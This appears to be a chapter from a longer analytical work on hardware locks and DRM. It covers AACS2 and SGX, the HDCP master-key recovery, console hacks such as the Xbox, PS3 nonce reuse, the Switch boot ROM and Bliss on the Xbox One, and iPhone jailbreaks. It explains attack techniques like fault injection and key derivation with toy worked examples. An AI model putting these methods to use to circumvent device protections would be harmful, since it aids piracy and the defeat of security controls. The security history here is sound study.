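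Attestation showed that the processor was out of date, but CyberLink's server served such machines anyway. To install Intel's fixes fully, an owner had to update the PC's firmware, which many people don't know how to do, and manufacturers typically took almost two months to offer the update after a flaw was disclosed. If CyberLink had required updated machines, it would have turned away many paying customers. The researchers found little wrong with the AACS2 design itself, but it could be no more secure than SGX.

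Intel had already begun to remove SGX from its consumer processors, starting with the eleventh generation. In *Intel's dropping of SGX prevents Ultra HD Blu-Ray playback on PCs*, Brinkmann (2022) explained that, as a result, people who bought a new PC could no longer play their Ultra HD Blu-ray discs on it. Intel confirms this on its support page. TechPowerUp reported that CyberLink said it couldn't help because it did not control the DRM rules.

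Pirated copies had no such requirement. In a forum for users of a disc-copying program, Billycar11 (2024) wrote in *AACSv2 UHD DRM finally fully cracked?* that members had keys for individual Ultra HD discs but no general AACS2 device key. If so, the hardware had protected the most valuable keys from the public for years, but films were leaking anyway. A customer with a new Intel PC could watch a disc copied to an ordinary file but could not play the disc itself with a licensed player.

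### How HDCP works

AACS protects a film on its way from the disc to the player. The player then sends the picture to a screen, and anyone could tap an unprotected cable to record it. To prevent this, Intel designed High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection (HDCP), which encrypts the signal on the cable. Intel's *High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection System* (2000) is the first version of the specification. HDCP also checks that the receiving device has a licence, so that a player won't send its best picture to a recorder connected in place of a television.

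Both devices need the same secret key to encrypt and decrypt the picture, but they may come from different manufacturers and have never been connected before. Each device has a public number, which it gives to anyone, and a private key, which it keeps. The licensing authority makes all the private keys from one secret table of numbers, the matrix M. Here is a small version:

```
      2   7   1
M  =  5   3   8
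      4   6   9
```

The authority makes a player's private key, uM, by adding the rows of M that correspond to the 1s in the player's public number, u. If u is (1, 1, 0), it adds the first and second rows and gets (7, 10, 9). For a screen, it adds the columns that correspond to the 1s in the screen's public number, v, to make the private key, Mv. If v is (0, 1, 1), it adds the second and third columns and gets (8, 11, 15).

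When someone connects the player to the screen, the two exchange public numbers. The player uses the screen's number to pick the second and third entries of its own private key and adds them, getting 10 + 9 = 19. The screen uses the player's number to pick the first and second entries of its own key and gets 8 + 11 = 19. Both have calculated uMv, the sum of the four entries of M where the chosen rows and columns cross. An eavesdropper who knows u and v cannot calculate this sum without one of the private keys.

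The real M has 40 rows and 40 columns of 56-bit numbers. Each public number has 20 ones and 20 zeros, and each private key consists of 40 numbers. Sums that grow too large for 56 bits start again from zero, like a car's mileage counter.

### Why forty keys reveal the secret

In 2001, before most televisions had HDCP, Crosby, Goldberg and colleagues, in *A Cryptanalysis of the High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection System*, showed that enough private keys would reveal M. Suppose an attacker opens three players in the small example:

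| Player's public number | Private key | What the key is |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (1, 1, 0) | (7, 10, 9) | row 1 + row 2 |
| (1, 0, 1) | (6, 13, 10) | row 1 + row 3 |
| (0, 1, 1) | (9, 9, 17) | row 2 + row 3 |

Adding the first two keys and subtracting the third gives (4, 14, 2), which is twice row 1, so row 1 is (2, 7, 1). The attacker subtracts row 1 from the first key to get row 2 and from the second key to get row 3, and now has all of M.

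This works because HDCP makes private keys using only addition. Each key is a simple equation about the rows of M, and with 40 unknown rows, an attacker needs about 40 independent equations, meaning that none follows from the others. Crosby and colleagues tested random sets of public numbers by computer. A set of 40 was enough about 30 per cent of the time, 44 in 94 per cent of trials, and 50 almost always. The final calculation would take a few seconds on a desktop computer.

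Devices give out their public numbers freely, so an attacker could check whether a set of devices would be enough to recover the master secret before opening any of them. The attacker might not even need to open one, because any licensed manufacturer could buy 10,000 key pairs from the licensing authority for $16,000 and use them to derive the secret.

Anyone with M could calculate the private key for any public number, and so listen in on any connection or impersonate any device. HDCP players refuse screens whose public numbers are on a revocation list, but someone with M could make a new key at any time. They could also build a screen that repeats the player's public number back to it, then calculates the matching private key. The authority could not blacklist such a screen, because it would have no fixed number.

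The cryptographer Rolf Blom had published a scheme very similar to HDCP's in the 1980s and recognized at once that users who pooled their keys could break it. Intel's designers had wanted a circuit of fewer than 10,000 logic gates to keep it cheap. Crosby and colleagues estimated that standard cryptography would fit in under 30,000 and recommended abandoning HDCP.

The industry went ahead with HDCP. About five years later, Felten wrote in the CITP Blog post *HDCP Could Have Been Better* that the warning had apparently not changed Hollywood's plans.

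### The master key appears

In September 2010, someone anonymously posted a 40-by-40 table of numbers on the website Pastebin, with short instructions for making keys from it. Intel tested it and confirmed that it was the HDCP master key. The company did not know who had posted it or how they had obtained it.

Two of the people responsible, segher and Wanda (2024), described their work in *The Master Key*, a talk at the Chaos Computer Club's congress in December 2024. They recalled starting with the firmware updates that manufacturers publish for their devices. One update contained an HDCP key pair by mistake, and they then found others, seven to nine in all. They considered buying many Mac laptops but could not easily extract the keys.

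Wanda had been studying Nvidia's graphics chips for a project to write a free driver. Each graphics card stored its own encrypted HDCP key, which a protected part of the chip decrypted. But the secret used to decrypt these keys was the same in every chip of that type, and a design flaw let Wanda work it out bit by bit. Wanda could then extract the HDCP key from any card with that type of chip. Nvidia's next generation of chips lacked the flaw, so the group had to look for a narrow range of older models.

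A fellow hacker called Bushing bought about 45 of the cards from an online shop. The group read out the keys and returned the cards. The price had risen since the purchase, and the shop refunded the current price, so they made a profit. The number of cards was close to the number Crosby and colleagues had calculated nine years earlier would be needed.

The real equations had more than one solution, because dividing by two can have more than one answer in arithmetic where numbers return to zero after reaching a limit. Any solution would produce working keys. But segher worried that the one they published might reveal which devices the keys came from, and so filled the undetermined parts with random numbers. The group offered the result to WikiLeaks and, after WikiLeaks declined, posted it themselves.

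HDCP gave each device its own key, which is the usual defence against "break once, run everywhere". This didn't help because all the keys were made by addition from the same table, the master key. No single device contained that table, but one shared secret in an old graphics chip gave access to dozens of device keys, and those were enough to recover the table and compromise every HDCP device in the world.

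### Intel's reply

Intel thought the damage would be limited. According to TechSpot, Intel told CNET that several hundred licensees would go on using HDCP and that it had legal remedies against anyone who built a device to exploit the leak. Dark Reading's *Intel Confirms HDCP Encryption Key Leak* reports that Intel spokesman Tom Waldrop said he did not believe anyone could use the key in software. A pirate would have to build hardware to handle the video stream, whereas anyone with a PC could run DeCSS.

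Hardware was a modest obstacle to using the leaked key. In 2011, researchers at Ruhr University in Germany used the key and a programmable circuit board to decrypt the signal between a Blu-ray player and a television, Techgage reported. Andrew "bunnie" Huang, a hardware designer, used the key in a product that could add graphics to an encrypted picture without decrypting the film. He argued in Bunnie Studios' *Implementation of MITM Attack on HDCP-Secured Links* that a lawful use like this made it harder to treat the key as only a tool for piracy.

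But Intel was largely right about its licensees. In *Understanding the HDCP Master Key Leak* on the CITP Blog, Felten called HDCP "a dead letter" as security but expected little to change for consumers. He thought large electronics companies would probably keep taking licences. He considered HDCP less a security system than a way of shaping the electronics market.

Pirates also had little need for the key. In *HDCP Master key just cracked?*, a forum thread started by hajj_3 (2010), another member pointed out that someone could always have bought a licensed receiver chip, let it decrypt the signal, and passed the picture on unencrypted. AACS keys were leaking too, so a pirate could copy the film straight from the disc, which is easier than recording the decompressed picture from a cable and compressing it again. These easier methods are probably one reason nine years passed between the warning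 and the leak.

### What HDCP 2 changed

The second version of HDCP drops the shared table. Cryptography Engineering's *Reposted*, a 2012 analysis by the cryptographer Matthew Green, describes how it works. Each screen has its own key pair for RSA, a standard method of public-key encryption, and a certificate signed by the licensing authority. The player checks the certificate and the list of cancelled devices, then picks a random secret and encrypts it so that only that screen can read it. Extracting the keys of 40 or even 4,000 screens does not reveal the key the authority uses to sign certificates.

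The new version of HDCP also checks that the screen is nearby by requiring it to respond to a message within seven milliseconds. This should stop anyone from sending the protected signal to a distant receiver over the internet.

Green found mistakes in HDCP 2.1, although its cryptographic parts were standard. To save time on later connections, a screen could encrypt the shared secret and have the player store it. An attacker who had recorded an earlier connection could pose as a player and trick the screen into decrypting that secret. The distance check was also flawed because an attacker between the two devices could get them to follow different versions of the procedure and so gain as much time as they liked. The licensing authority changed both parts in version 2.2, which protected new devices.

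These were repairable errors in a sound design, whereas version 1 could not be repaired without replacing the keys in every device. People still owned devices that used version 1, though. A screen bought in 2009 doesn't get HDCP 2 when the standard changes, so a manufacturer that wants its new player to work with that screen has to keep supporting the broken system.

### What the locks achieved

The locks did restrict companies that wanted to sell products openly. An electronics company needs keys that the authority will not cancel, and to get them it must sign a licence that limits what its products may do. Licensed Blu-ray players, for example, had to check for an audio watermark called Cinavia. Eckersley expected the rules to shut out free software, whose users would have no lawful way to play their discs and would turn to piracy. A commenter on Felten's post who claimed to develop HDMI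 products listed fees of $15,000 for the HDMI licence, another $15,000 for HDCP keys, and $100,000 for a compliance test. If those figures are right, the system was a serious barrier to a small firm, though only a nuisance to one as large as Sony.

These obligations survived the leaks because they depended on the threat of lawsuits as well as on secrecy. A large manufacturer that used the published HDCP key to make televisions without a licence would have saved a small part of its costs but risked lawsuits in its main markets, while anonymous file-sharers had much less to lose.

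It is harder to say how much copying the locks prevented. They probably stopped some people from duplicating a disc for a friend, because copying took a special program that might need updating for the latest films. But a person who can't copy a disc may be able to download the film, and Biddle and colleagues had argued that one skilled copier could supply everyone else. To meet that standard, AACS would have had to stop SlySoft, the Doom9 forum and everyone like them, and it failed within months of the release of its first discs.

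A Blu-ray disc has to contain everything a player needs except the player's own keys, and nobody can alter it after the sale. A streaming service that uses Widevine can refuse a compromised device within a day instead of waiting 90 days for new discs. But it still has to send its highest-quality video to some customers' homes, where one of them may manage to copy it.

The music industry eventually took the darknet paper's advice. By 2009 Apple was selling songs on iTunes without DRM, competing with free copies that had never had it. Film studios have kept DRM and the licences that go with it.

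## Game consoles that were opened: Xbox, Xbox 360, PlayStation 3 and Switch

A copied console game needs a console that will run it, while a pirated film plays on almost any device, so console makers have put most of their effort into controlling the machine. Hackers have published detailed accounts of how they defeated each attempt, which makes consoles some of the best evidence on how long a company can control what software a computer runs.

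A console is much like a PC. The original Xbox had an Intel processor, a hard disk and a cut-down version of Windows. But one company designs the hardware, writes the system software and decides which games to sign, so it avoids the trouble Microsoft had getting PC makers and software companies to adopt Palladium. It also has a strong financial reason to lock the machine. As Harrison, Jessurun and Tehranipoor (2024) explain in *SoK*, makers sell consoles below cost and recover the money from game sales. They lose money on customers who copy games or want only a cheap computer. Attackers can buy as many consoles as they need and take them apart at home.

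### Xbox

Microsoft released the Xbox in November 2001. To save money, the company used an ordinary Intel processor, which had no room for Microsoft's own boot ROM, so the engineers put the first 512 bytes of start-up code and a secret key in a neighbouring chip. When the console started, the code and key travelled unencrypted to the processor, which used them to decrypt and check the next program. Microsoft assumed that the connection between the chips was too fast for amateurs to tap.

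Andrew Huang, the hardware designer who later built a product around the leaked HDCP key, was then a doctoral student at MIT. Reading the secret out of the chip would have required an electron microscope, and commercial equipment for tapping the connection cost more than $25,000. But the connection carried only ten signals, on wires that ran in straight lines across the circuit board. Huang made a tap from a $33 circuit board and recorded the traffic with a programmable chip he already had for his thesis, and a suitable chip would have cost about $50 (Huang 2002, *Keeping Secrets in Hardware*).

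Every Xbox contained the same key, so Huang had to extract it only once. A second mistake made the key far more useful, because the start-up code checked only the last 32 bits of the decrypted program. Microsoft had planned to use a cipher that would garble everything after an alteration, including those bits, but switched late in the design to one that didn't. Anyone with the key could therefore rewrite the rest of the program, and the Xbox would still run it. Companies began selling modchips, small circuits that feed a console altered start-up software. Some modchips clipped on without soldering.

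Microsoft scrapped thousands of chips it had already made and issued new ones with a different key and a better check. The new key still crossed the same connection, and hackers obtained it within two weeks of the revised consoles' release. The new check used a method with a known weakness, which let hackers alter the program without changing its fingerprint.

Hackers also used altered saved games to take over the console through software, and a bug in how its main menu loaded fonts let them make the change permanent. Microsoft fixed the menu, so hackers put the old version back. When Microsoft blacklisted the old version, they used a second program with the same bug, and when it blacklisted that too, they used a third. The third came on the disc of every game with online features, and those games ran it each time they started. Microsoft could not blacklist it without breaking games that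 customers had bought.

### Xbox 360

For the Xbox 360, released in November 2005, Microsoft paid for a custom processor with the boot ROM inside it. A hypervisor, a small program with more power than the operating system, checked each program's signature and stopped it from being altered afterwards. The processor encrypted programs in memory. It also contained fuses that an update could blow permanently, so the console would refuse older software with known flaws.

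Pirates avoided these defences by attacking the disc drive. The processor relied on the drive to check whether a disc was genuine, so pirates reprogrammed the drive to report copies as genuine. Microsoft bought drives from several suppliers, and early models did little to protect their own software. Harrison and colleagues describe a long series of revisions. Hackers could read one drive's secret key through a connector by interrupting the power, and they could read the key of its replacement through a different connector. When Microsoft tried to block reprogramming with a wire sealed inside a chip's casing, hackers sold kits that guided a drill to the wire. A console with an altered drive could play copied games, because they still carried valid signatures, but it couldn't run unsigned software such as Linux.

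Running unsigned code on the Xbox 360 required a flaw in the hypervisor, and an update on 31 October 2006 introduced one. A program asks the hypervisor for a service by number. The new version checked only the lower half of the number but then used all of it, so an attacker could change the upper half, pass the check and send the hypervisor to memory that the attacker controlled. The discoverer, writing as Anonymous Hacker (2007) in *Xbox 360 Hypervisor Privilege Escalation Vulnerability*, had unsigned code running by 16 November, about a year after the console's launch. Microsoft released a patch six days after receiving the full details.

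Hackers then looked for ways to put the flawed version back. This required a check value that only the console could calculate. The console compared their guess with the correct value one byte at a time and stopped at the first wrong byte, so a slightly longer wait meant another byte was correct. Using these delays, they could find the whole value in less than a day.

In August 2009 Microsoft blocked another attack by replacing the bootloader on consoles in people's homes. Domke and Steil (2009), who led a project to run Linux on the Xbox 360, warned that about one in a thousand bootloader updates fails on other systems, and that a failure would leave the console beyond repair. They estimated that the update put tens of thousands of consoles at risk. They wanted owners to refuse it, so their estimate calls for some caution, but Microsoft evidently accepted that some consoles would break in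 order to maintain the lock.

Two years later a hacker called GliGli published an attack that used fault injection rather than a bug in the hypervisor. An added chip sends the processor a reset signal too short to restart it. If the signal arrives just as the processor is comparing a program's fingerprint with the expected one, the processor wrongly registers a match. According to Hackaday's *Run unsigned code on any Xbox* (2011), the attack succeeded about one time in four and could take minutes, but it worked on every model, including the newer slim ones.

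Microsoft added random delays and repeated checks to the start-up software, but hackers found ways to return to older versions. When Microsoft removed the circuit-board wires that hackers used to time the signal, they attached a plastic clip to the processor's own contacts. The last hardware revision, sold only near the end of the product's life, turned off the timing signal inside the processor and may also have filtered out short resets. Harrison and colleagues report that experts widely consider this revision secure against physical attack.

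### PlayStation 3

Sony's PlayStation 3 went on sale in November 2006 and resisted attack for much longer. It had a hypervisor and a processor core that could isolate itself from the rest of the machine while it decrypted and checked software. Its official OtherOS feature let owners install Linux, though without access to 3D graphics.

In August 2010 a USB device called PSJailbreak went on sale. It emulated several USB devices at once and sent the PlayStation 3 malformed descriptions of them, which caused the operating system to run the device's code. The attack did not compromise Sony's hypervisor, but unlike Microsoft's, that hypervisor did not check that programs were signed, so owners could run copied games from the hard disk. Sony fixed the bug in an update, but a leaked Sony service program then allowed people to reverse the update.

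That December, a group called fail0verflow gave a talk at the Chaos Computer Club's congress about a more basic failure. *Console Hacking 2010* (bushing, marcan and colleagues, 2010) showed that Sony's private signing key could be calculated from the signatures Sony made with it. Two of the group's members, bushing and segher, had helped recover the HDCP master key a few months before.

Sony used a standard signature method named ECDSA. To sign a program, a company starts with the program's fingerprint, *e*, its own private key, *k*, and a random number, *m*. It calculates a number *R* from *m* alone, and then calculates:

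S = (e + kR) / m

The signature consists of *R* and *S*. Anyone can find out *e*, *R* and *S*, but that leaves one equation with two unknowns, *k* and *m*, so the key is safe. The company must choose a new *m* for every signature. If it uses the same *m* for two programs, *R* is also the same, and subtracting one equation from the other gives both secrets:

m = (e₁ − e₂) / (S₁ − S₂), and so k = (mS₁ − e₁) / R

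If *R* is 5, the fingerprints are 7 and 1, and the matching values of *S* are 11 and 8, then *m* = (7 − 1) / (11 − 8) = 2 and *k* = (2 × 11 − 7) / 5 = 3. The real calculation uses enormous numbers and keeps only remainders, but the algebra is the same.

Sony had not randomised *m* at all, which SiliconANGLE (2011) called "an ugly failure in basic well-documented methodology". Hackers could now sign programs with signatures that the console could not distinguish from Sony's. Within days George Hotz, known for unlocking the iPhone, published a key from one of the first programs the console runs.

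Sony insisted that it could fix the flaws, according to Open Rights Group's *A hacker's playground*. It issued new keys for much of the software. But bushing and colleagues pointed out that Sony could neither update nor revoke two of the earliest programs in the start-up sequence, so it could fix those only in new consoles. Owners of older consoles could also decline Sony's updates.

PSJailbreak allowed piracy on the PlayStation 3 months before anyone published the flaw in Sony's signatures, so getting the signatures right would not have kept the console secure for its whole life, contrary to a reader's comment on Schneier on Security (2012). The signature mistake mattered mainly because it led to a break that Sony could not fully undo, unlike the others.

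### Nintendo Switch

Nintendo launched the Switch in March 2017 with an Nvidia chip, the Tegra X1, which Android devices also used. The chip's boot ROM has a recovery mode that loads software over USB when a device won't start. This mode was meant to accept only signed software, but a bug in how it handled USB messages let an attacker take control before it checked the signature.

Kate Temkin, a member of the ReSwitched hacking project, and the group fail0verflow each found the flaw and reported it privately. fail0verflow's *ShofEL2, a Tegra X1 and Nintendo Switch exploit* describes the bug as so obvious that several people had discovered it independently. The group had given Google, whose Android devices often used Tegra chips, 90 days' warning, but someone else published the flaw two days before the deadline. Silicon Republic's *Researcher finds ‘unpatchable’ vulnerability in Nintendo Switch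 consoles* (2018) reported the flaw on 24 April, about 13 months after the Switch launched.

Because the flaw is in the boot ROM, every Switch sold by then, nearly 18 million consoles, is permanently open. SecurityWeek reported that the flaw was believed to affect every Tegra chip released before the X2. Owners have the small inconvenience of connecting the console to another device and repeating the attack at each start. Nintendo began selling consoles with corrected chips later in 2018. Modchip makers eventually used fault injection to defeat the protection on these as well, but their customers had to open the case and solder in a chip.

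### Did Sony provoke the attack?

Members of fail0verflow argued that the PlayStation 3 took so long to be hacked because Sony had allowed Linux on it. Skilled hackers, they said, attack a console to run Linux or their own programs, and pirates then use what they find. While Sony allowed Linux, those hackers had little reason to attack the PlayStation 3. Their slides listed how long other devices had lasted: 12 months for the Xbox 360, four months for the original Xbox, one month for Nintendo's Wii, and 11 days for the iPhone. The PlayStation 3 had lasted four years, but by their count only about 12 months after Sony stopped allowing Linux.

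The dates make it hard to accept the argument in *Playstation 3 Hacking*, a 2010 blog post, that the console would never have been hacked if Sony had kept OtherOS.

| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| November 2006 | The PlayStation 3 goes on sale with OtherOS. |
| September 2009 | Sony launches a slimmer model without OtherOS. |
| January 2010 | Hotz uses OtherOS on an older model to break into the hypervisor. |
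| April 2010 | Sony removes OtherOS from older models. |
| August 2010 | PSJailbreak appears, and piracy follows. |
| December 2010 | fail0verflow reveals the signature flaw. |

Hotz attacked the PlayStation 3 through OtherOS, the feature that let owners run Linux, before Sony removed it from consoles that already had it. PlayStation Blog's *PS3 Firmware (v3.21) Update* (2010) gave "security concerns" as the reason for the removal, and Shacknews' *Next PS3 Firmware Update Removes Linux Support* noted that people had reportedly used OtherOS to hack the console. The Chaos Communication Congress programme dated the first hacks to soon after the removal, which fits this order only if that removal was the slim model's launch without OtherOS in September 2009.

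Even before that, some Linux users were looking for a way around the block on 3D graphics, according to one of the speakers at the congress. The speaker's remark is in a transcript that DLA Piper, Sony's law firm, filed in court when customers sued over the removal of OtherOS. So the official Linux feature did not satisfy everyone, and it gave attackers a place to start.

Some people also attacked consoles for piracy. The makers of PSJailbreak were selling a product, and pirates had broken the PlayStation 2 even though it had an official Linux kit. On the Xbox 360, pirates were using altered disc drives before anyone had broken the hypervisor. The group's table left the drives out because, as the same speaker put it, "we don't care about piracy". Leaving them out is reasonable for someone who wants to run Linux, but it makes the link between Linux and break-ins look stronger than it was.

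The evidence better supports a weaker version of the argument, that a maker who locks out Linux users and hobbyists as well as pirates gives all of them a reason to work on the same lock. In 2003 the Xbox Linux Project tried to separate Linux users from pirates. It offered to help Microsoft close security holes quietly in return for a way to run Linux, and when Microsoft ignored the offer, it released a method designed to reject copied games. Sony's removal of OtherOS angered some capable people, and fail0verflow cited it as the motive for their work on the PlayStation 3. The removal probably led people to find the signature flaw sooner, but Sony had already made the mistake, and anyone with two signatures could have found it.

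fail0verflow's *Console Hacking 2015* concluded that pirates had effectively been the only users of the group's PlayStation 3 work. Linux ran on the console again, but few people cared apart from former OtherOS users. Hobbyists did build a large community on the Wii, where the group's Homebrew Channel had about a million users by 2010, though that was only about one for every 73 consoles sold.

Later consoles don't settle whether letting owners run their own software makes a console less likely to be hacked. Sony never offered Linux on the PlayStation 4, released in 2013, and fail0verflow had Linux running on it about two years later. The Xbox One didn't offer Linux either, but it later let hobbyists run their own programs, and its security held for over a decade.

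### Online bans and the newest consoles

A maker that can't fix a hacked console can still ban it from its online service. In November 2009 Microsoft banned a large number of modified Xbox 360s, by some reports as many as a million. A banned console still plays games from discs, including copied ones, but its owner can't play against other people online. It therefore loses most of its value to someone who bought it mainly for online games. A ban costs the maker almost nothing, and the owner can't reverse it with a modchip.

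The maker must first find out which consoles people have modified. fail0verflow noted that existing software on the Switch could not detect its method as long as the owner left the built-in storage untouched. Many owners therefore keep two copies of the system software, an unaltered one for playing online and an altered one that they keep offline. Nintendo can look for other signs, such as two consoles using the same game cartridge's unique identity at once.

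Within weeks of the Switch 2's release in June 2025, Nintendo banned some consoles from its online services after their owners had used a cartridge that can hold copied games. Some of these owners said they had copied only games they owned. A ban stays with the console when someone sells it, so a second-hand buyer may be the one who loses online access. A month before the launch, Nintendo had changed its American user agreement to let it make a console permanently unusable if the owner breaks the rules, but these bans affected only online services.

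A day after the Switch 2 launched, a hacker ran code inside one of its programs but had no control over the rest of the system. By the start of 2026, nobody had published a way to take over the whole console.

The PlayStation 5, released in November 2020, has been easier to open, but only for some owners. Hackers published an attack on its operating system in 2022, one on the hypervisor of its earliest software in 2024, and attacks on software versions less than a year old in 2025. Sony fixed these flaws in updates, and online play requires the latest version, so an owner who wants a jailbroken console usually has to stay offline and stop updating.

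At the end of 2025 someone posted what appeared to be keys from the PlayStation 5's boot ROM. If they are genuine, Sony can't change them in consoles it has already sold. Such keys let hackers decrypt the start-up software and search it for mistakes. Unlike the key that hackers worked out from Sony's signatures in 2010, they don't let anyone sign their own software.

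## Locks that held for years: the iPhone and the Xbox One

Hackers had broken into both of Microsoft's earlier consoles before it released the Xbox One on 22 November 2013, but nobody publicly defeated the new console's core security until March 2026. Apple's iPhone, which some supporters of controls on AI chips cite as a precedent, was jailbroken within two weeks of its 2007 launch but later became much harder to jailbreak. Each company had a say in everything from the main chip to the list of approved programs, about as favourable a position as the maker of a consumer lock can have.

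### Making an attack cost more than ten games

Tony Chen led development of the Xbox One's security from 2011 to 2013, according to his Microsoft profile. He first described the design publicly in 2019, in talks such as *Guarding Against Physical Attacks* (Chen, 2019).

Chen's team treated the console's owner as the attacker. They expected owners to open the case, connect equipment to any pin and replace any part with an imitation. *Platform Security Summit 2019 impressions. Part 1* (2019), an attendee's account published by 3mdeb, reports that the team aimed to make an attack cost more than ten games, or about $600. Someone who would have to spend that much to play copied games might as well buy them. The team did not try to stop attackers who could afford the tools that semiconductor companies use to analyse chips.

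This budget determined which parts of the console the team could trust. The circuits in the main chip were too small for anyone to alter cheaply, so the team trusted only that chip. The console treats anything it reads from the disc drive, the hard disk or even its own memory as possibly forged.

A small security processor inside the main chip runs the boot ROM and checks each later program before it starts. It also controls the keys. The hardware makes each key available only during the stage of start-up that needs it, then blocks access to it until the next restart, so an attacker who takes over a later program can't get the earlier keys. When the console loads a game, the chip decrypts it and re-encrypts it with a different key before sending it to memory. Someone who taps the wires to the memory chips, as Huang did on the first Xbox, therefore records only encrypted data. As on the Xbox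 360, permanent fuses stop the owner from going back to older software.

The console also keeps programs apart in virtual machines, which are software imitations of separate computers. Xbox One Research, a hobbyist project that documents the console, describes three systems. The host controls the hardware, a second runs the menus and ordinary apps, and a third runs the game. A flaw in a video app might give an attacker control of the apps' virtual machine, but not of the game or the host.

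Microsoft assumed that some of these layers would fail. According to RE//verse's *Hacking the Xbox One* (2026), the summary of a conference talk, the keys change with the software, so an attacker who breaks one version can't use it to decrypt or run later updates and games. Microsoft could replace every layer except the boot ROM.

Chen told his audience that both the Xbox One and the PlayStation 4 had gone nearly six years without a break that allowed piracy or cheating. That was true of his own console, the Xbox One, but hackers had jailbroken the PlayStation 4 by 2016, according to Kotaku.

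### A break that stayed in one virtual machine

In 2024 Emma Kirkpatrick and Lander Brandt released an exploit called Collateral Damage, which worked on the Xbox One and its successors, the Xbox Series X and S. It started from Game Script, an app in Microsoft's store that let people write small programs, and took control of the kernel of the virtual machine that runs apps. De Meo reported in *Xbox Series X New Kernel Exploit Collateral Damage Released Online* that one of the exploit's developers did not consider it a jailbreak. Anyone who switched on the console's official developer mode already controlled the same virtual machine.

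Xbox One Research's *A few things have happened since the last news recap* (2024) recorded that Microsoft patched the flaw, removed Game Script from the store and blacklisted it. On the first Xbox, Microsoft could not blacklist a flawed program because games that people had bought depended on it, but nothing depended on Game Script.

The virtual machines worked as intended, with one exception. Brandt later wrote on the discussion site Hacker News, in a thread that crtasm started, *Microsoft's 'unhackable' Xbox One has been hacked by 'Bliss'*, that the exploit never reached the host system. But other hobbyists found they could read decrypted games from the part of the console it did reach, which neither Brandt nor Kirkpatrick had expected. So the contents of some games leaked, but the console still would not run copies of them.

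### Bliss

Markus Gaasedelen, a security researcher, attacked the boot ROM because it was the only part Microsoft could not replace. It contains about 19 kilobytes of code. A commenter in crtasm's thread said that someone had to photograph the chip with an electron microscope to obtain the code, and that the code hardly helped because it had no known bugs.

The remaining option was fault injection, which attackers had used against the Xbox 360 and Microsoft had prepared for. The boot ROM pauses for random lengths of time, so an attacker can't easily tell which instruction the chip has reached. Microsoft also switched off the signals engineers normally use to follow a start-up, and made the code check that no step had been skipped. Gaasedelen built his own instruments to infer the chip's progress from faint clues such as its power consumption.

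His attack, Bliss, briefly drops the chip's voltage twice during one start-up. The first drop makes the chip skip the instructions that set up memory protection, which normally confines each part of the boot ROM's code to its own area. The second comes while the chip is copying the start of the next program from flash memory, which the attacker can rewrite. It makes the chip jump to the attacker's data and run it as code. This happens before any signature check, so the attacker controls everything that runs afterwards, including the hypervisor and the games.

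Semiconductor Engineering's *Breaking The “Unhackable” Xbox One* puts the success rate of each glitch at about one per cent. Both have to work in the same start-up:

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000

A machine that restarts the console automatically would need 10,000 attempts on average to succeed, and would have about a 63 per cent chance of succeeding within the first 10,000. These odds apply only after the attacker has found the right timing, which took millions of trial runs.

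Microsoft can't patch a boot ROM, but Pure Xbox reported that Bliss works only on the original 2013 model, not the later Xbox One S or One X. It also requires several hardware modifications. TechSpot noted speculation that someone would turn it into a modchip, but expected little practical harm to Microsoft and thought it might mainly help archivists who want the console's games to outlast its online services. Microsoft's servers can still recognise a 2013 console, so the company could choose to trust those consoles less.

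### Why nobody opened it sooner

The lock succeeded by the standard Chen's team set. Microsoft stopped making the Xbox One in 2020, so the console spent its whole commercial life without a public break that let people play copied games. One commenter in crtasm's thread said that even a year would have been a success and that a whole console generation was "an unqualified triumph". That seems fair, since Microsoft's aim was to sell games.

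It is harder to tell how much the engineering contributed, because attackers also had less reason to try to break the Xbox One. The PlayStation 4 outsold it by about two to one. Many Xbox One games were also available for PCs, where pirates could copy them instead. From 2016, owners could also run their own programs in the official developer mode, including emulators, which imitate older consoles.

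Developer mode can't explain why the lock held for the first two years, because hobbyists didn't have it yet. Low sales also explain less than they seem to, since tens of millions of people still owned the console and the first person to open it would have become famous among hackers. The way Gaasedelen eventually broke in is better evidence that the engineering was strong. He had found no easily exploited mistake like the ones that exposed the first Xbox and the PlayStation 3, and had to put a great deal of skilled work into two unreliable glitches.

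Still, the design was meant to resist a customer with $600 to spend. Its designers never planned to stop a company or government with a chip laboratory, so the console's long record is little evidence of how well it would have resisted one.

### How an iPhone decides what to run

The first iPhone had a handful of built-in programs and no way to add others. Veale (2026), in *Into the iPhone*, calls this one of the oddest things about the phone, since other handheld devices of the time accepted new software. Hackers removed the restriction before Apple opened its App Store in 2008. Apple stayed in charge by making the store the only official source of apps.

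Once secure boot has started Apple's kernel, the kernel enforces code signing on apps by checking each app's code piece by piece as it loads into memory. Most apps also can't write new instructions into memory and run them, because otherwise an approved app could download and run an unapproved program. Developers can sign apps for their own phones, but a free signature expires after seven days.

Code signing shows who approved an app, and people at Apple decide what to approve. Veale reports that Apple's reviewers spent about 13 minutes on each app. Apple has removed apps at the request of governments, including tools for avoiding censorship in China. The lock that keeps out malicious software therefore also gives governments a single company to pressure.

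The iPhone's Secure Enclave is a separate processor inside the main chip, with its own boot ROM and encrypted memory. It protects the keys to the owner's files. The kernel can use these keys through the Secure Enclave but can't read them, so an attacker who has taken over the kernel still can't copy them to a faster computer and guess the owner's passcode there.

Apple also controls which versions of iOS people can install. When someone updates or restores an iPhone, the phone sends Apple's server its unique identity, the version requested and a random number. If Apple still allows that version, the server signs an approval for that phone and version. The random number is different each time, so a saved approval won't normally work later. Apple usually stops approving an old version within a few weeks of releasing a new one. Owners don't have to update, but phones install updates automatically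 by default, and someone who updates by mistake can't go back. This is a problem for jailbreakers, who usually need a version with a flaw that Apple has since fixed.

### Nineteen years of jailbreaks

In the early years, jailbreaking was popular and easy. JailbreakMe required only a visit to a web page, and people used the evasi0n tool on about seven million devices within four days of its release in 2013. These early jailbreaks were often untethered, meaning they survived a restart, while most later ones had to be run again after each one.

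| Date | Public jailbreak or exploit | How far it reached |
| --- | --- | --- |
| July 2007 | First iPhone jailbreak | The only model on sale |
| October 2010 | limera1n, a boot ROM flaw | Models up to the iPhone 4, permanently |
| July 2011 | JailbreakMe 3.0 | Current phones, until Apple patched it nine days later |
| February 2013 | evasi0n | Nearly all devices running iOS 6 |
| October 2015 | Pangu 9 | iOS 9, the last untethered jailbreak for a decade |
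| September 2019 | checkm8, a boot ROM flaw | iPhone 4S to iPhone X, permanently |
| May 2020 | unc0ver 5.0 | Current phones, until Apple patched it nine days later |
| May 2023 | Dopamine | iOS 15, which Apple had already replaced |
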